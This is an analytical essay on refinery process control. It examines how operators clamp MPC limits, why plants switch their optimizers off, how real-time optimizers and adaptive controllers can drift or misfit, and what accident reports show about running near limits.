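Some controllers have two sets of limits for each variable. *Process variable generalized graphical device display and methods regarding same* (Guerlain, Jamieson and Bullemer, 2005), a Honeywell patent, describes outer limits that engineers set and inner limits that operators set within those. An operator can tighten a limit freely but can loosen it only as far as the engineers' value, so limits can drift inward more easily than outward. This protection works only if someone has entered the outer limits. *Nuclear and Process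 Control Plants*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides that covers the patent's display, includes a symbol for a variable with no engineering limits defined.

### Open or locked limits

Boder describes two schools of thought about how much operators should be able to change. Most plants give them as much freedom as possible. Operators often know about a sticking valve or a doubtful thermocouple before the control engineer does, and this freedom lets them change one limit while the rest of the controller keeps running. Boder adds that good operators use the freedom creatively and think harder about which constraints matter.

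The few sites that take the other approach lock most of the limits. Operators can switch the controller on or off and change only a handful of essential values. They can't gradually narrow the limits until the controller does nothing, so if they dislike what it is doing, they have to switch it off. Boder sees this as an advantage because it forces engineers to deal with the underlying problem.

Locking the limits also prevents operators from loosening them to increase production. But an operator who wants an extra five degrees of margin because a sensor looks wrong must then either turn the controller off or leave it running against a limit that may be wrong. Having two sets of limits avoids that choice but leaves operators free to tighten every limit they can access.

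### A catalytic cracker with no room left to optimize

A refinery once asked Boder to look at a large optimization scheme on its catalytic cracker. Separate controllers ran the reactor, the regenerator, the debutanizer (a column that separates butane and lighter material from gasoline) and several other distillation columns, and an optimizer coordinated them all. Someone had switched the optimizer off, and it had stayed off for quite a while.

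Boder found that nearly all the controllers below the optimizer were up against limits, which left the optimizer no freedom to improve anything. Over time, the operators had narrowed most of the high and low limits on flows, temperatures and pressures, a practice engineers call clamping. They had also clamped many of the controlled variables, including product analyses, unit temperatures, safety limits, valve positions and pressure drops. Once the high and low limits on a variable nearly meet, the range becomes a fixed setpoint, and the operator is in effect running the plant by hand through the controller's screen.

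Elnawawi and colleagues, drawing on earlier human-factors research, explain how clamps build up. Someone tightens a limit for good reason when an instrument malfunctions or part of the unit runs abnormally. Conditions may take days or weeks to return to normal, and by then people may forget to restore the old limit. Each forgotten clamp can remove one of the controller's degrees of freedom.

Apparently nobody decided on the total, as in the drift that Rasmussen and Dekker described, but the operators in Boder's case moved the plant away from its limits, and the refinery lost profit as a result. An optimizer with no freedom can't push the plant back toward those limits. However, Boder doesn't give operating points from before and after, so we don't know how much distance the operators restored. Some of the clamps, like the minimum heat in the table, may have restored none.

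Operators probably clamp the limits because they have to deal with the upset when a unit crosses one, while the profit from running close to it goes to the company. *Under the Hood with MPC* (Hebert, 2012) quotes Richard McCormick of the systems integrator Mick Automation as saying that operators keep a "safety cushion" between the process and its real constraints. The size of the cushion depends on their knowledge and experience. MPC removes it, and clamping is one way for operators to get it back.

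The refinery case shows that operators can strongly resist an optimizer's push toward limits. Because of this resistance, the number of controllers installed in refineries overstates how much experience the industry has with optimizers that were free to push toward those limits.

### How common is clamping?

Boder calls clamping the most common problem he has seen with multivariable controllers, in petrochemical plants as well as refineries. But companies call in a consultant when a controller is in trouble, so he probably sees clamping more often than he would at randomly chosen plants. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) supports him in general terms, reporting that companies commonly found their controllers switched off, or with limits "pinched in" so far that the controllers delivered little benefit.

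The industry's usual measure is the service factor, the share of time for which a controller is switched on. Oil & Gas Journal cites an average of 86 percent from a Shell survey and 77 percent from a study of ethylene plants by the consultancy Solomon. The same article sorts MPC applications by what became of them:

- 25 percent failed within months of commissioning.
- 40 percent failed within about three years, with inadequate support and no monitoring.
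- 25 percent kept delivering benefits, though reduced ones, with good support but no monitoring.
- 10 percent delivered increasing benefits, with both support and monitoring.

It seems inconsistent that two thirds of controllers failed within three years if the average controller was on about 80 percent of the time. Perhaps the surveys left out the abandoned ones, or perhaps "failed" includes controllers that stayed on but achieved little. The pessimistic figures need some caution because they are twenty years old, the article gives no source for the breakdown, and its second part presents a software product for monitoring controllers.

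Company reports are more positive but include fewer measurements. Statoil's 2012 slides list normal operation with a service factor of at least 99 percent as a step in an MPC project, so the figure is a goal rather than a measured result. *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, by Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, describes more than 100 controllers across 20 Saudi Aramco facilities. Its Aramco co-authors say use is clearly better at sites where operators attend basic MPC training and talk regularly with the engineers, but they don't give the percentages.

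A controller can be on all year with every limit narrowed, so even an accurate service factor would miss clamping. Elnawawi and colleagues recommend a more revealing measure from earlier research, the share of time each MV is free to move. This measure still doesn't distinguish a valve that has physically run out of travel from one that an operator has restricted. To tell them apart, someone has to compare the limits in the controller with those in its documentation.

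Vargan, Puk and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers* for a distillation column on a refinery's catalytic cracker. One of the team works for the Slovak refiner Slovnaft. The analysis covered 58 high and low limits on 29 variables over 48 hours. For each hour, they calculated the best steady operating point under the operators' limits. They then returned one limit to its documented value, recalculated, and took the difference as the loss from that limit.

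Vargan and colleagues present one hour in detail, during which eight limits were active. They set one aside because the variable had already passed its soft limit. Of the other seven, four were at their documented values and three were tighter, at 368 instead of 369, 316 instead of 326, and 191.5 instead of 195. The operators restored the first to its documented value after 12 hours. Vargan and colleagues recommended a closer look at the other two.

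This is much milder than what Boder found. Most of the active limits were where the engineers had set them, and one of the three changes was clearly temporary. Two days on one column can't show what is typical. Vargan and colleagues say that operators usually tighten limits but sometimes relax them. They don't say how often, or whether production pressure was the reason.

Their method could help answer that. It recommends restoring the documented value whenever an active limit differs from it, so it would pick up loosened limits as well as tightened ones. But that would be bad advice if the operator had tightened the limit because of a faulty sensor, so someone still has to ask the operator why they changed it.

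### What operators see and what they misread

Much of operators' mistrust of the controller comes from its screens. For *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) carried out a cognitive task analysis, a study of what people have to know, notice and decide to do a job. They concluded that the displays of the time, which were tables of numbers spread across several pages, did not support operators well in monitoring the controller, diagnosing its problems or adjusting it.

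MIT OpenCourseWare's slides reproduce a page of this kind for the temperature of a regenerator bed. The current value is 579.3, the predicted value is 579.36 and the eventual steady value is 581.36. The limits are 400 and 600. The page also has about twenty other entries, such as error weights, ramp rates and scaling factors. Another page shows the gains for 15 controlled variables against 11 inputs.

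Guerlain and colleagues redesigned the display to give each variable a small gauge. Long lines mark the engineers' limits, shorter lines between them mark the operators' limits, and a circle marks the current value. The circle changes colour as the value approaches or passes the operators' limits. Extra symbols show whether the controller is maximizing or minimizing the variable, and whether a valve is fully open or shut. A clamped variable is easy to spot because its short lines sit close together between widely spaced long lines. The redesign also includes an overview of all the variables, with alerts and trends.

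Few plants seem to have benefited from the new display. Elnawawi and colleagues heard from industry contacts that companies had not adopted it as widely as expected, and they write that many of the problems it addressed remained in commercial products two decades later.

They developed their own tools at the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia, where the catalytic cracker's controller has more than 100 variables. Each variable has a measurement, a target, and upper and lower limits, so plotting them all takes over 400 lines. Their main tool is a coloured map with a row for each variable and a column for each moment. The colour shows whether the variable was free, at its upper limit, at its lower limit, given up by the controller as infeasible, or out of service.

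One test used 32 hours of data in which the target for the feed rate had unexpectedly dropped. The analysis first removed every variable whose status had not changed, then grouped the rest by similarity, so that variables that changed status together appeared side by side. The table of gains then shows which of these could have affected the feed. This narrows the search considerably, but the user still needs to know how the unit works and what the controller is supposed to do. *Visualizing Industrial Multivariable Control Constraints In Operations* also points out that a simple list of active limits isn't always enough, because the limits interact.

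Forbes and colleagues describe a correct move that can look wrong to operators. On a paper machine, steam pressures in two dryer sections control the moisture of the paper at two points. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target, and one of the steam pressures reaches its maximum. Two separate control loops would bring the first moisture back to target and leave the second one off. MPC lets the first moisture fall below its target because that brings the second closer to its own. Some operators understand this at once, but many who are used to single loops think the controller has overreacted. A refinery controller may make such trade-offs among dozens of variables.

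Operators can also misread the effects of their own changes. In the propane column, raising the minimum heat cut the feed from 4 to 3. An operator who came on shift two days later would see a controller holding back feed for no obvious reason, and might clamp something else or switch the controller off. Elnawawi and colleagues show with a similar two-variable example that clamping one limit can reverse the direction of the controller's best move. Boder has seen some operators complain that a controller doesn't work without realizing that their own changes caused the trouble.

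Nobody seems to know how much of the industry's control trouble comes from operators' poor understanding. *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs of Field and Control Room Operators* (Kluge, Nazir and Manca, 2014) cites an estimate that as many as 60 percent of automated control loops perform poorly because operators don't understand or handle them well. Oil & Gas Journal gives a similar figure, that 40 to 80 percent of basic loops could be significantly improved, but attributes the problems mainly to valves, sensors, tuning and design.

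Controlled experiments could help to settle this. In *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC) and Human Operators*, Ranjan and Kaisare observe that few studies have tried to measure operators' difficulties with MPC. At the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, they built a simulated plant with two reactors, a separator and a recycle stream. The plant's product turns into an unwanted by-product if it overheats. An MPC controller sets the temperatures, and the experimenters can introduce disturbances and equipment failures. The operator sees a realistic control screen and a table of the controller's actions. The software logs every keystroke and mouse movement, and researchers can add eye tracking or recordings of brain activity. They can use this set-up to compare people who override a faulty controller with people who override a sound one, which is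 hard to arrange in a working refinery.

### Why operators override

Operators sometimes override the controller for safety. It may lack a constraint that they consider essential, because the designers missed it or the plant has changed. Boder advises engineers to ask several shift operators during the design which constraints they watch and how they relieve them. Many people in the industry also expect operators to switch the controller off in a serious upset. McCormick says that MPC is not designed for abnormal situations.

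Operators also override the controller for convenience. When one variable causes trouble in a large controller, they tend to switch the whole controller off instead of isolating the problem. Some like running the unit themselves, and Boder compares them to drivers who dislike cruise control.

Some operators also switch the controller off because they don't trust it. An operator who missed the training because of a long break, or who normally works outside on the equipment, may face a controller they have never seen. Boder considers it quite reasonable for them to switch it off. Forbes and colleagues warn that operators may turn MPC off whenever they don't understand a move, and may leave it off for the rest of the shift.

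A service factor does not show why operators overrode the controller. A figure of 77 percent could come from operators who caught real faults or from operators who preferred manual control, and only a record of their reasons would distinguish the two. Overriding the controller for convenience does not necessarily make the plant safer. Elnawawi and colleagues say that people running a unit by hand typically keep a larger safety margin, but they also show that the plant varies more under manual control, which reduces the protection the larger margin provides.

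### Taking over by hand

An override protects the plant only if someone notices the trouble, understands it well enough to intervene, and can run the unit without the controller. Forbes and colleagues describe operators who hand all responsibility to MPC and then blame it for every problem in the process, though they don't say how common this is. Such an operator is unlikely to notice the controller pushing toward a false limit, especially when a biased sensor makes everything on the screen look normal.

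Operators who do notice may have little time to respond. Krebsbach and Musliner (2003), in *Plant + Control System + Human*, draw on visits to more than five refineries and over a week of formal observation. They found that while advanced control was on, operators took no part in the functions it controlled, and when something went wrong, they typically turned it off and took over everything at once. By then, advanced control had pushed the plant to the extremes of its operating range, where conditions could deteriorate quickly. Krebsbach and Musliner compare this to starting a recovery near the bottom of a cliff. A major incident can also set off hundreds of alarms within seconds.

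This is the weakness in the last row of the propane table. Switching the optimizer off stops it from pushing further, but doesn't restore any of the distance it has already used. Clamping the right limits beforehand restores some of that distance, which gives the operator more time.

The basic loops keep working after the operator turns MPC off, and they too can respond wrongly. Krebsbach and Musliner studied an incident in which a catalytic cracker lost half its combustion air when a blower malfunctioned. The temperature in the riser, the pipe where the cracking takes place, began to fall. The basic loop there responds to a low temperature by adding hot catalyst, which made the imbalance worse. The plant's official procedure was to enter a falsely low temperature target so that the loop would stop adding catalyst. To get through an incident like that, an operator has to understand the plant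 and predict what the remaining automation will do.

People also make mistakes. Krebsbach and Musliner describe an operator who typed 99 instead of 9 for a valve opening, the kind of slip that can disrupt a unit for hours. They also saw operators take shortcuts with written procedures, and a trainer who noticed such errors but would not raise them with whoever made them, for fear of offending them.

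Skill is the hardest of the three requirements to maintain. The ASM Consortium is a Honeywell-led research group that includes refiners and chemical companies. Its *Effective Automation to Improve Operator Performance* (2007) says that people find it difficult to keep up their operating skills in an automated plant, yet need those skills most when the automation can't cope. McCormick says that operators quickly lose their feel for how far to move each variable once MPC is out of service.

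More direct evidence comes from Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills*, a podcast about research on this question. The guest says that some plants now run without APC from time to time so that operators can practise. This training is very expensive because the plant gives up whatever the controller would have earned. In an invented example, a controller earns 5,000 dollars a shift and each of five crews practises without it for one shift a quarter, so a year of practice costs 100,000 dollars. The guest adds that practice would be easier to schedule if skills took four months to fade, which implies that they start to fade sooner. Since practice costs more when the controller earns more, operators may be least able to take over from the most successful optimizers.

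McCormick thought in 2012 that accurate simulators were the best solution but still too expensive for most companies and hard to maintain. Kluge and colleagues report that simulators have been common in the chemical industry since the 1990s, but they find no clear reasoning behind when, how or how often companies use them. Many control-room operators first worked outside on the equipment and learned from the upsets they happened to experience, so their understanding of the plant depends partly on chance. Kluge and colleagues want operators to practise on many simulated failures, including some they aren't warned about, and to learn how MPC and RTO calculate their answers.

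Cheaper measures may help too. A research review described by Ruhr University Bochum (2022) covered ways to slow skill loss in high-risk industries. Its lead author, Marina Klostermann, says even simple refreshers, such as watching a video of a task, can restore skills. Less experienced employees gain more from practical exercises than from rehearsing the task mentally.

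## What happens when an optimizer updates its own model?

An MPC controller normally keeps the same gains until an engineer replaces them. Real-time optimization (RTO), the slower layer above it, re-estimates part of its own model before each calculation. Of the refinery software with a long record, RTO comes closest to learning while it runs the plant. Refineries and petrochemical plants have used it for more than 35 years, according to Umesh Mathur, the engineer interviewed in Control Global's *Smart manufacturing for excellence in process plants*.

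### One round of real-time optimization

Mathur says that a large RTO model can have a million equations. Nearly all of them stay fixed. Most commercial packages use what Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad (2022), in *Real-Time optimization as a feedback control problem*, call the two-step approach, which fits the model to the plant and then optimizes it. In more detail, one round goes like this:

1. The software waits until the plant is steady, because its model describes only settled operation.
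2. It reconciles the measurements. Suppose the meters show 100 tonnes an hour entering a column, and 60 and 43 leaving. These can't all be right. If the three meters are equally reliable, the best correction changes each by 1, giving 101 in, and 59 and 42 out.
3. It re-estimates a few parameters, such as the fouling of a heat exchanger, the speed of a reaction or the efficiency of a compressor, so that the model matches the data as closely as possible.
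4. It updates the prices, reads the current limits from the control system and calculates the most profitable steady operating point.
5. It passes the new targets to MPC, which moves the plant toward them.

Operators and engineers set the limits in step 4, so RTO can't loosen a limit by updating its model, but it can change which limits the plant runs against. The updates may help engineers detect the kind of margin loss that is hardest to see, because a rising fouling estimate can be an early sign that the safe value of a limit has dropped. An engineer still has to notice the estimate and change the limit.

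Even the first step, deciding whether the plant is steady, involves judgement. *Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems* (2016) examined two commercial packages running on crude distillation units at two Brazilian refineries. Over 23 days, a standard statistical test almost never classed a set of eight flows and temperatures as steady. One of the packages used the same test with an extra tolerance that the user could set, and this version classed them as steady nearly all the time. The package therefore sometimes fitted its steady-state model while the plant was still changing.

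### A good fit can lead to the wrong optimum

Suppose a reactor's true profit is 40u − 2u², where u is its temperature in degrees above some base. More heat converts more feed at first, but eventually destroys product. The best temperature is u = 10, which earns 200.

The RTO model calculates profit as θu − u², which understates the damage from heat. Its one adjustable parameter, θ, represents catalyst activity. In each round, the software sets θ so that the model matches the measured profit exactly, then moves the reactor to the model's optimum, u = θ/2.

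| Round | Temperature, u | Measured profit | Fitted θ | Next temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 128 | 36 | 18 |
| 2 | 18 | 72 | 22 | 11 |
| 3 | 11 | 198 | 29 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 14.5 | 159.5 | 25.5 | 12.75 |
| Eventually | 13.3 | 177.8 | 26.7 | 13.3 |

In round 3 the reactor is within a degree of its best temperature, and the software moves it away again. The reactor ends up 3.3 degrees too hot and earns about 22 less than it could. The model fits the data perfectly in every round, so refitting it doesn't help.

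Refitting matches the model's profit to the plant's, but the optimum depends on the slope of the profit curve. At 13.3 degrees the model's curve is flat, while the reactor is losing about 13 in profit for each extra degree. A model is adequate for RTO only if refitting it at the plant's true optimum leaves the plant there. This model is inadequate because refitting it at the true optimum of 10 degrees gives a θ of 30 and a next target of 15 degrees. Marchetti, François and colleagues (2016), in *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization*, say that the conditions for adequacy are difficult to achieve and to verify.

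The same thing happens in the Williams-Otto reactor, a standard test problem in which the simulated plant has three reactions and the model has two. Marchetti and colleagues report that the two-step approach fits the concentrations very well but misses the optimum, while all six versions of a method called modifier adaptation reach it.

Modifier adaptation doesn't re-estimate θ. It corrects the level and slope of the model's profit and limits directly, using measurements from the plant. If the model expresses a limit as G(u) ≤ 0, the corrected limit at the current operating point u_k is

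G(u) + ε + λ·(u − u_k) ≤ 0

where ε is the measured value minus the predicted one, and λ is the measured slope minus the predicted slope. The ε term does the same job as the correction b in an MPC controller. The λ term is what MPC lacks.

In the reactor, suppose θ stays at 26.7 and the temperature is 13.3 degrees. The slope correction for profit is −13.3, so the corrected model is 13.3u − u², with its optimum at 6.7 degrees. The best temperature is 10 degrees, so the reactor would now be as far below it as it was above it before, and another full correction would send it back up to 13.3. Engineers usually prevent this swinging by taking only part of each step. With these numbers, going halfway takes the reactor to 10 degrees, and it stays there.

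Correcting the slope would also help the propane column whose model greatly overstated how much heat lowers the impurity. With the true slope, the optimizer would remove the extra heat, and the refinery would make more money and have more margin.

Measuring the slopes takes a long time. The simplest way is to move each target separately, wait for the plant to settle and compare the results. A unit with ten targets that takes two hours to settle needs 20 hours of testing, and the feed may have changed by the end. Methods that reuse past operating points need fewer tests, but only if those points are spread out enough. Most of the applications that Marchetti and colleagues list have fewer than five inputs. Five were experiments on real equipment, four in laboratories and one in industry. *Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems* calls such methods virtually absent from industry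 because the tests disrupt production so much.

The mathematical guarantee also covers only the point where modifier adaptation settles, if it settles at all. That point meets the plant's true limits and optimality conditions, but the steps toward it can cross a limit.

### Three months on a crude unit

In the Brazilian data, one package had a model of about 100,000 equations and ran 1,000 times in three months. The step that reconciled measurements and updated the model's parameters converged in only 59.7 percent of those runs.

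Eleven of the parameters described the crude oil's distillation profile, meaning how much of it boils off in each temperature range. The refinery changed its crude about once a week, so they should have stayed almost constant between estimates an hour and a half apart. But many of them often jumped by as much as 20 percent, and some combinations of values could describe an oil that makes no physical sense. The engineers had put bounds on the parameters, but this tended to push the error into other estimates.

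The likely explanation is that the few adjustable parameters have to compensate for all the model's other errors, including values it treats as constant but that actually vary. A drifting thermometer could likewise appear in the model as a change in the crude or a less active catalyst. People could still see that something was wrong, because anyone who knew the crude schedule would know that the oil hadn't changed that much in one morning. They couldn't have checked a parameter with no physical meaning this way.

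The financial results were weak too. Every converged run predicted a higher profit, as expected of an optimizer, but the median predicted gain was 0.01 percent. By the start of the next run, profit was usually below what the previous run had predicted. The predicted and later profits both come from the same imperfect model, so they don't measure what the refinery actually gained or lost, but they suggest that many of the moves were responses to noise. The detailed data come from one system, and a better-designed one might do much better.

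### Why plants switched their optimizers off

Oil & Gas Journal's *Real-time optimization for refining* (2003) counted about 100 large RTO applications in refineries worldwide, compared with 5,000 APC applications. There doesn't seem to be a public count of how many of the 100 stayed in use. Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad conclude that industry uses RTO less than one would expect from its economic benefits.

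In a 2011 review, Mark Darby and others identified the wait for steady state as a fundamental limit of real-time optimization (RTO). If a unit takes six hours to settle and something disturbs it every four, the software may go days without a valid update. Good models are also expensive to build, the calculations can fail to converge, and the RTO's best operating point may conflict with the site's monthly plan. An RTO system also needs engineers who understand both the plant and the mathematics. Companies without them get less benefit from the system and often turn it off. Marlin and Hrymak wrote in 1997 that users most wanted a system they could easily understand.

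RTO can also disturb the MPC controller beneath it. In *RTO has not Realized its Potential Due to Conflict with MPC*, Cutler, Golden and Johnston (2014) object to having two optimizers solve the same problem with different models. They say the conflict with RTO's nonlinear optimizer routinely leaves MPC's linear program without a feasible solution. As the controller drops lower-ranked CVs to find one, its solution flips back and forth and it becomes unstable. Constraint ranking works well for occasional conflicts, but in this case RTO keeps creating new ones.

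Cutler's company had its own solution to offer, but some plant owners had similar complaints. In *Shifting Real Time Optimization Tasks to Plant-Wide APC Layer*, Wu (2019) of the chemical company LyondellBasell writes that key difficulties include coordination with APC and the use of steady-state models on plants that are rarely steady. An article on the trade site Digital Refining reports that a Borealis ethylene plant tested a conventional RTO and found it too slow for the plant's changing operation, though the article favours the product that Borealis chose instead.

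Mathur is far more positive. He says successful systems are typically online 99 percent of the time or more, provided the owners train and keep the staff to maintain them. His account is compatible with the gloomier ones if only a minority of companies do this.

Refineries switched RTO off mostly because of cost, upkeep and poor performance. That is mildly reassuring about safety, but switching it off also means refineries have much less experience with optimizers that update their models than with ordinary MPC.

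Companies are still installing new systems. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Improving Delayed Coker Unit Margin* (2026) describes a closed-loop system at the SATORP refinery in Saudi Arabia, on a unit that turns heavy residue into lighter products and coke. The optimizer, APC and basic controls exchange data automatically.

Kaufmann, Seeböck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Optimization for a Multi-Reactor Polymerization Process*, give a fuller account from plastics plants run by their company, Borouge International. The company installed RTO systems in 2023 and 2025 and planned a third for 2026. The software continuously adjusts a catalyst-deactivation parameter so that the predicted production rate matches the measured one. It applies new targets only when the plant is at or near steady state, and operators can switch it to an advice-only mode. The first system ran in that mode for several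 weeks before it began applying targets itself.

In the 2025 plant, one reactor had traditionally run at conservative settings. RTO found settings that used much less catalyst for the same output. Kaufmann and colleagues report no violations of safety or quality limits during commissioning. They say the company has used the same kind of estimation in its nonlinear MPC for more than 20 years and found it robust. Although this is the company's own assessment, it is the best evidence here that a narrow automatic update can work for a long time.

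The operators have since adopted the RTO's targets, so the plant runs closer to the optimum even when the RTO is off. If the old settings included a safety margin that nobody had written down, turning off the RTO would no longer restore it.

### How MPC models go out of date

The models inside MPC controllers also become less accurate over time. Forbes and colleagues attribute this to changes in feedstock, worn instruments and equipment, and new ways of running the plant. They cite a Japanese survey published in 2010, in which 33 percent of MPC users said that responding to deteriorating performance was a major problem.

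An outdated or inaccurate model can lead an optimizer to make very large moves. Darby and colleagues warn that errors in the gains can give the optimizer "fictitious degrees of freedom". Suppose two valves affect two temperatures identically, so that opening either valve by one unit raises both temperatures by 1 degree. No combination of moves can then raise one temperature without changing the other. But if the model has one of the four gains as 1.05 instead of 1, it predicts that opening one valve 20 units and closing the other 20 will change only one temperature, by 1 degree. In the actual plant, these two large moves cancel out and neither temperature changes. Darby and colleagues add that this problem tends to get worse as controllers get larger.

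The usual remedy is another plant test. Testing and model fitting often take more than half the time of an MPC project, and engineers have to repeat at least part of the work after a major change to the plant. They used to run these tests with the controller off. Since the early 2000s they have increasingly used closed-loop tests, in which the controller keeps running while software adds small steps to its moves and tries to keep the plant within its limits. Forbes and colleagues describe one at a Saudi Aramco refinery, on a catalytic reformer, which makes high-octane gasoline components. The software moved seven inputs at once, and the test took about four days, much less time than the original test. Engineers began fitting models after the first day.

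Much of the rest can now be automated. Software can estimate the new models on a schedule, grade them from 1 to 5 and load them into a running controller. At least one vendor lets engineers set bounds on the estimates, so the software rejects impossible gains from the start.

Forbes and colleagues still want a person to approve the result, writing that "the engineer in the loop is there for a reason." They say engineers should scrutinize any model that strongly affects control and find out what changed in the plant to make the model change. Engineers who can't explain the change will struggle to support the controller later. Forbes and colleagues also see less need for fast adaptation in this industry, because most chemical processes change slowly.

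Many engineers choose simpler models to make this review easier, even though a more complicated model may fit slightly better. A common form has three numbers for each pair of variables: the size of the response, the delay before it starts and how long it takes. Someone who isn't a control expert can tell whether a 10-minute delay is plausible, and can correct it by hand.

The review may not happen often enough. In the monitoring scheme that Forbes and colleagues describe, site engineers check basic measures such as service factor every day or week, but specialists assess the models only monthly or quarterly. A model that goes wrong just after an assessment could run for three months before a specialist checks it, unless the operators complain first.

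Newer products may reduce the waiting. Yokogawa's page for its *Dynamic Real Time Optimizer (RT-OP)* describes a detailed plant model that supplies new gains when the plant's gains change, which could keep a controller accurate without repeated tests. But a wrong gain can send a plant to the wrong corner, as in the propane column, so checking the new gains before the controller uses them matters a great deal.

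### Controllers that adapt continuously

Since the 1950s, control engineers have also studied adaptive control, in which controllers keep re-estimating their models or settings without human approval. Its failures are well understood, and *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) reviews several. One of the earliest methods, the MIT rule, keeps adjusting a parameter in whatever direction reduces the current error. It works in some conditions and fails in others, and engineers could not predict which.

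Another failure comes from data that are too steady. Suppose a controller estimates the effect of heat on a temperature with the model

temperature = a·heat + c

and the true values are a = 10 and c = 0. For a week the heat stays at 5 and the temperature at 50. The pair a = 10, c = 0 fits these data, but so do a = 1, c = 45 and a = −1, c = 55. Noise can move the estimates gradually from one pair to another, and the prediction error never shows it.

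Now a disturbance lowers the temperature by 2 degrees. If the estimate of a has drifted to 1, the controller adds 2 units of heat, and the temperature rises by 20 degrees when it needed to rise by 2. If a has drifted to −1, the controller removes 2 units of heat, and the temperature falls another 20 degrees. The large swing gives the estimator good data, so the estimate quickly returns to the right value and the temperature settles. Then the estimate starts to drift again. Engineers call these episodes bursting. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) shows that they can affect a wide class of estimation methods when the inputs don't vary enough, and gives a lower bound on how severe the worst case can be.

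A good MPC controller keeps a refinery unit very steady, and the steadier the unit is, the less engineers can learn about the gains from the unit's normal operating data. To get that information, they run plant tests that deliberately disturb the unit.

A model can also leave out fast behaviour that hardly matters until the controller becomes more aggressive. Suppose a controller corrects part of the error in a flow every minute. In its model, each correction takes effect by the next reading, but the real effect arrives one reading later than that. If the controller corrects a quarter of the error each time, the errors run 1, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.31 and fade away, so the missing delay appears harmless. If it corrects the whole error each time, which would be right if the model were accurate, the errors run 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and never die out, and any stronger correction makes them grow.

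By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable, but the proofs assumed that the engineer knew a limit on how complex the plant's dynamics were. Real plants have small delays and fast dynamics that are left out of the model, as well as constant disturbances. In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that such controllers could become unstable under these conditions. Anderson describes their counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. He draws the narrower lesson that a fitted model is valid only for a limited range of controllers. An adaptive system may use its model to choose a new controller, which may then take the plant outside the conditions in which the model was valid.

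### What the remedies assume

Engineers have found ways to prevent these failures, but each one depends on something being true of the plant.

| Remedy | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Add test steps to keep the data informative | The plant can safely move far enough to show a response above the noise |
| Stop updating when the data contain little information | Someone has set the threshold correctly |
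| Keep each parameter within preset bounds | The true value lies inside them |
| Change the controller a little at a time | The plant doesn't change faster than the controller can follow |
| Switch among models prepared in advance | One of them is close to the real plant |

Test steps are hardest to use where margins are small. Darby and colleagues aim for a response at least six times the size of the noise. If a furnace-tube temperature fluctuates by half a degree, the test should move it by at least 3 degrees. A tube running at 608 °C with a limit of 610 °C doesn't have room for that, so the engineers would have to lower the temperature first and give up some profit.

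Bounds on the parameters are attractive because engineers can usually say which values are impossible. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, uses a smooth version of these bounds in a controller meant for aircraft and proves that the controller tolerates unmodelled dynamics. The proof requires a linear plant whose behaviour doesn't change over time and whose internal state is fully measurable. A fired heater meets none of these conditions because it is nonlinear, it cokes up, and it can have hot spots where there is no thermocouple. Bounds can also push error into other estimates, as they did when they kept the Brazilian crude parameters plausible.

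Industry often uses a simple form of the last remedy in the table. Forbes and colleagues describe paper machines with a separate model for each range of paper weights, and Darby and colleagues describe ethylene plants with a separate furnace model for each major feed. The software can adapt quickly because it only chooses among models that engineers have already tested. But if a feed arrives that nobody prepared for, all of the models may be wrong.

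### What refineries have let the software change

Refineries have mostly limited automatic updating to a few parameters. Nobody approves each new fouling factor that RTO calculates, but each one corresponds to a real piece of equipment, and the model's equations, the profit formula and the plant's limits stay as people set them. When engineers re-identify an MPC model, which can change hundreds of gains at once, they usually compare the new gains with the old ones and look for a physical reason for the difference.

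We can learn little from this experience about a system in which training changes thousands of parameters at once and none of them has a physical meaning. An engineer could not question a parameter's new value by pointing out that the crude hadn't changed. Engineers could still test the plant's response, and the reactor example suggests they would need to, because the model there fitted every measurement while the reactor ran 3.3 degrees too hot.

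## What does the accident record say about running near limits?

A reactor that runs 3.3 degrees too hot mostly loses money. Accident reports are the obvious place to look for worse consequences of running close to a limit. They might also help to test two claims made by people who know MPC. The first is that MPC removes a cushion operators used to keep between the plant and its limits, which should make accidents more likely. The second is that steadier control keeps the plant from exceeding its limits as often, which should make accidents less likely.

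### Both claims can be true of one furnace

The furnace tube from the earlier example ran at 595 °C on average before MPC and at 608 °C with it. Its alarm is at 625 °C and its design value is 650 °C. Suppose the temperature had a standard deviation of 10 degrees under manual operation, so it stayed within 10 degrees of its average about two thirds of the time, and that MPC cuts the standard deviation to 2 degrees.

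Before MPC, the alarm value was 3 standard deviations above the average. If the variation followed a normal curve, the tube spent about 12 hours a year above that value. With MPC, the alarm value is 8.5 standard deviations above the average, and ordinary variation would practically never reach it.

If a pump fails and the tube heats by 3 °C a minute whatever the controller does, the tube reaches the design value in 18 minutes from 595 °C, but in 14 minutes from 608 °C. The smaller margin leaves the operator four fewer minutes to respond. A refinery that installs MPC therefore gets better protection against everyday variation and somewhat worse protection against large, sudden upsets. Which effect matters more depends on what causes accidents.

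As in the earlier calculation, the hotter tube also ages about 2.4 times as fast. Steadier control offsets a little of this, because creep speeds up so sharply with temperature that hot swings add more damage than cool swings prevent. With the standard deviations above, the tube ages about 1.9 times as fast as it did under manual operation. If it failed for this reason, it would do so years later, and investigators would identify creep as the cause.

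### A search for MPC in accident reports

A keyword search for MPC, APC and RTO in accident reports from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) and comparable bodies found no accident that investigators blamed on any of the three. The search did not cover the full text of every report, so it can't rule out such a case. King's remark that APC applications have caused many major upsets suggests that APC has caused incidents too small for a public investigation.

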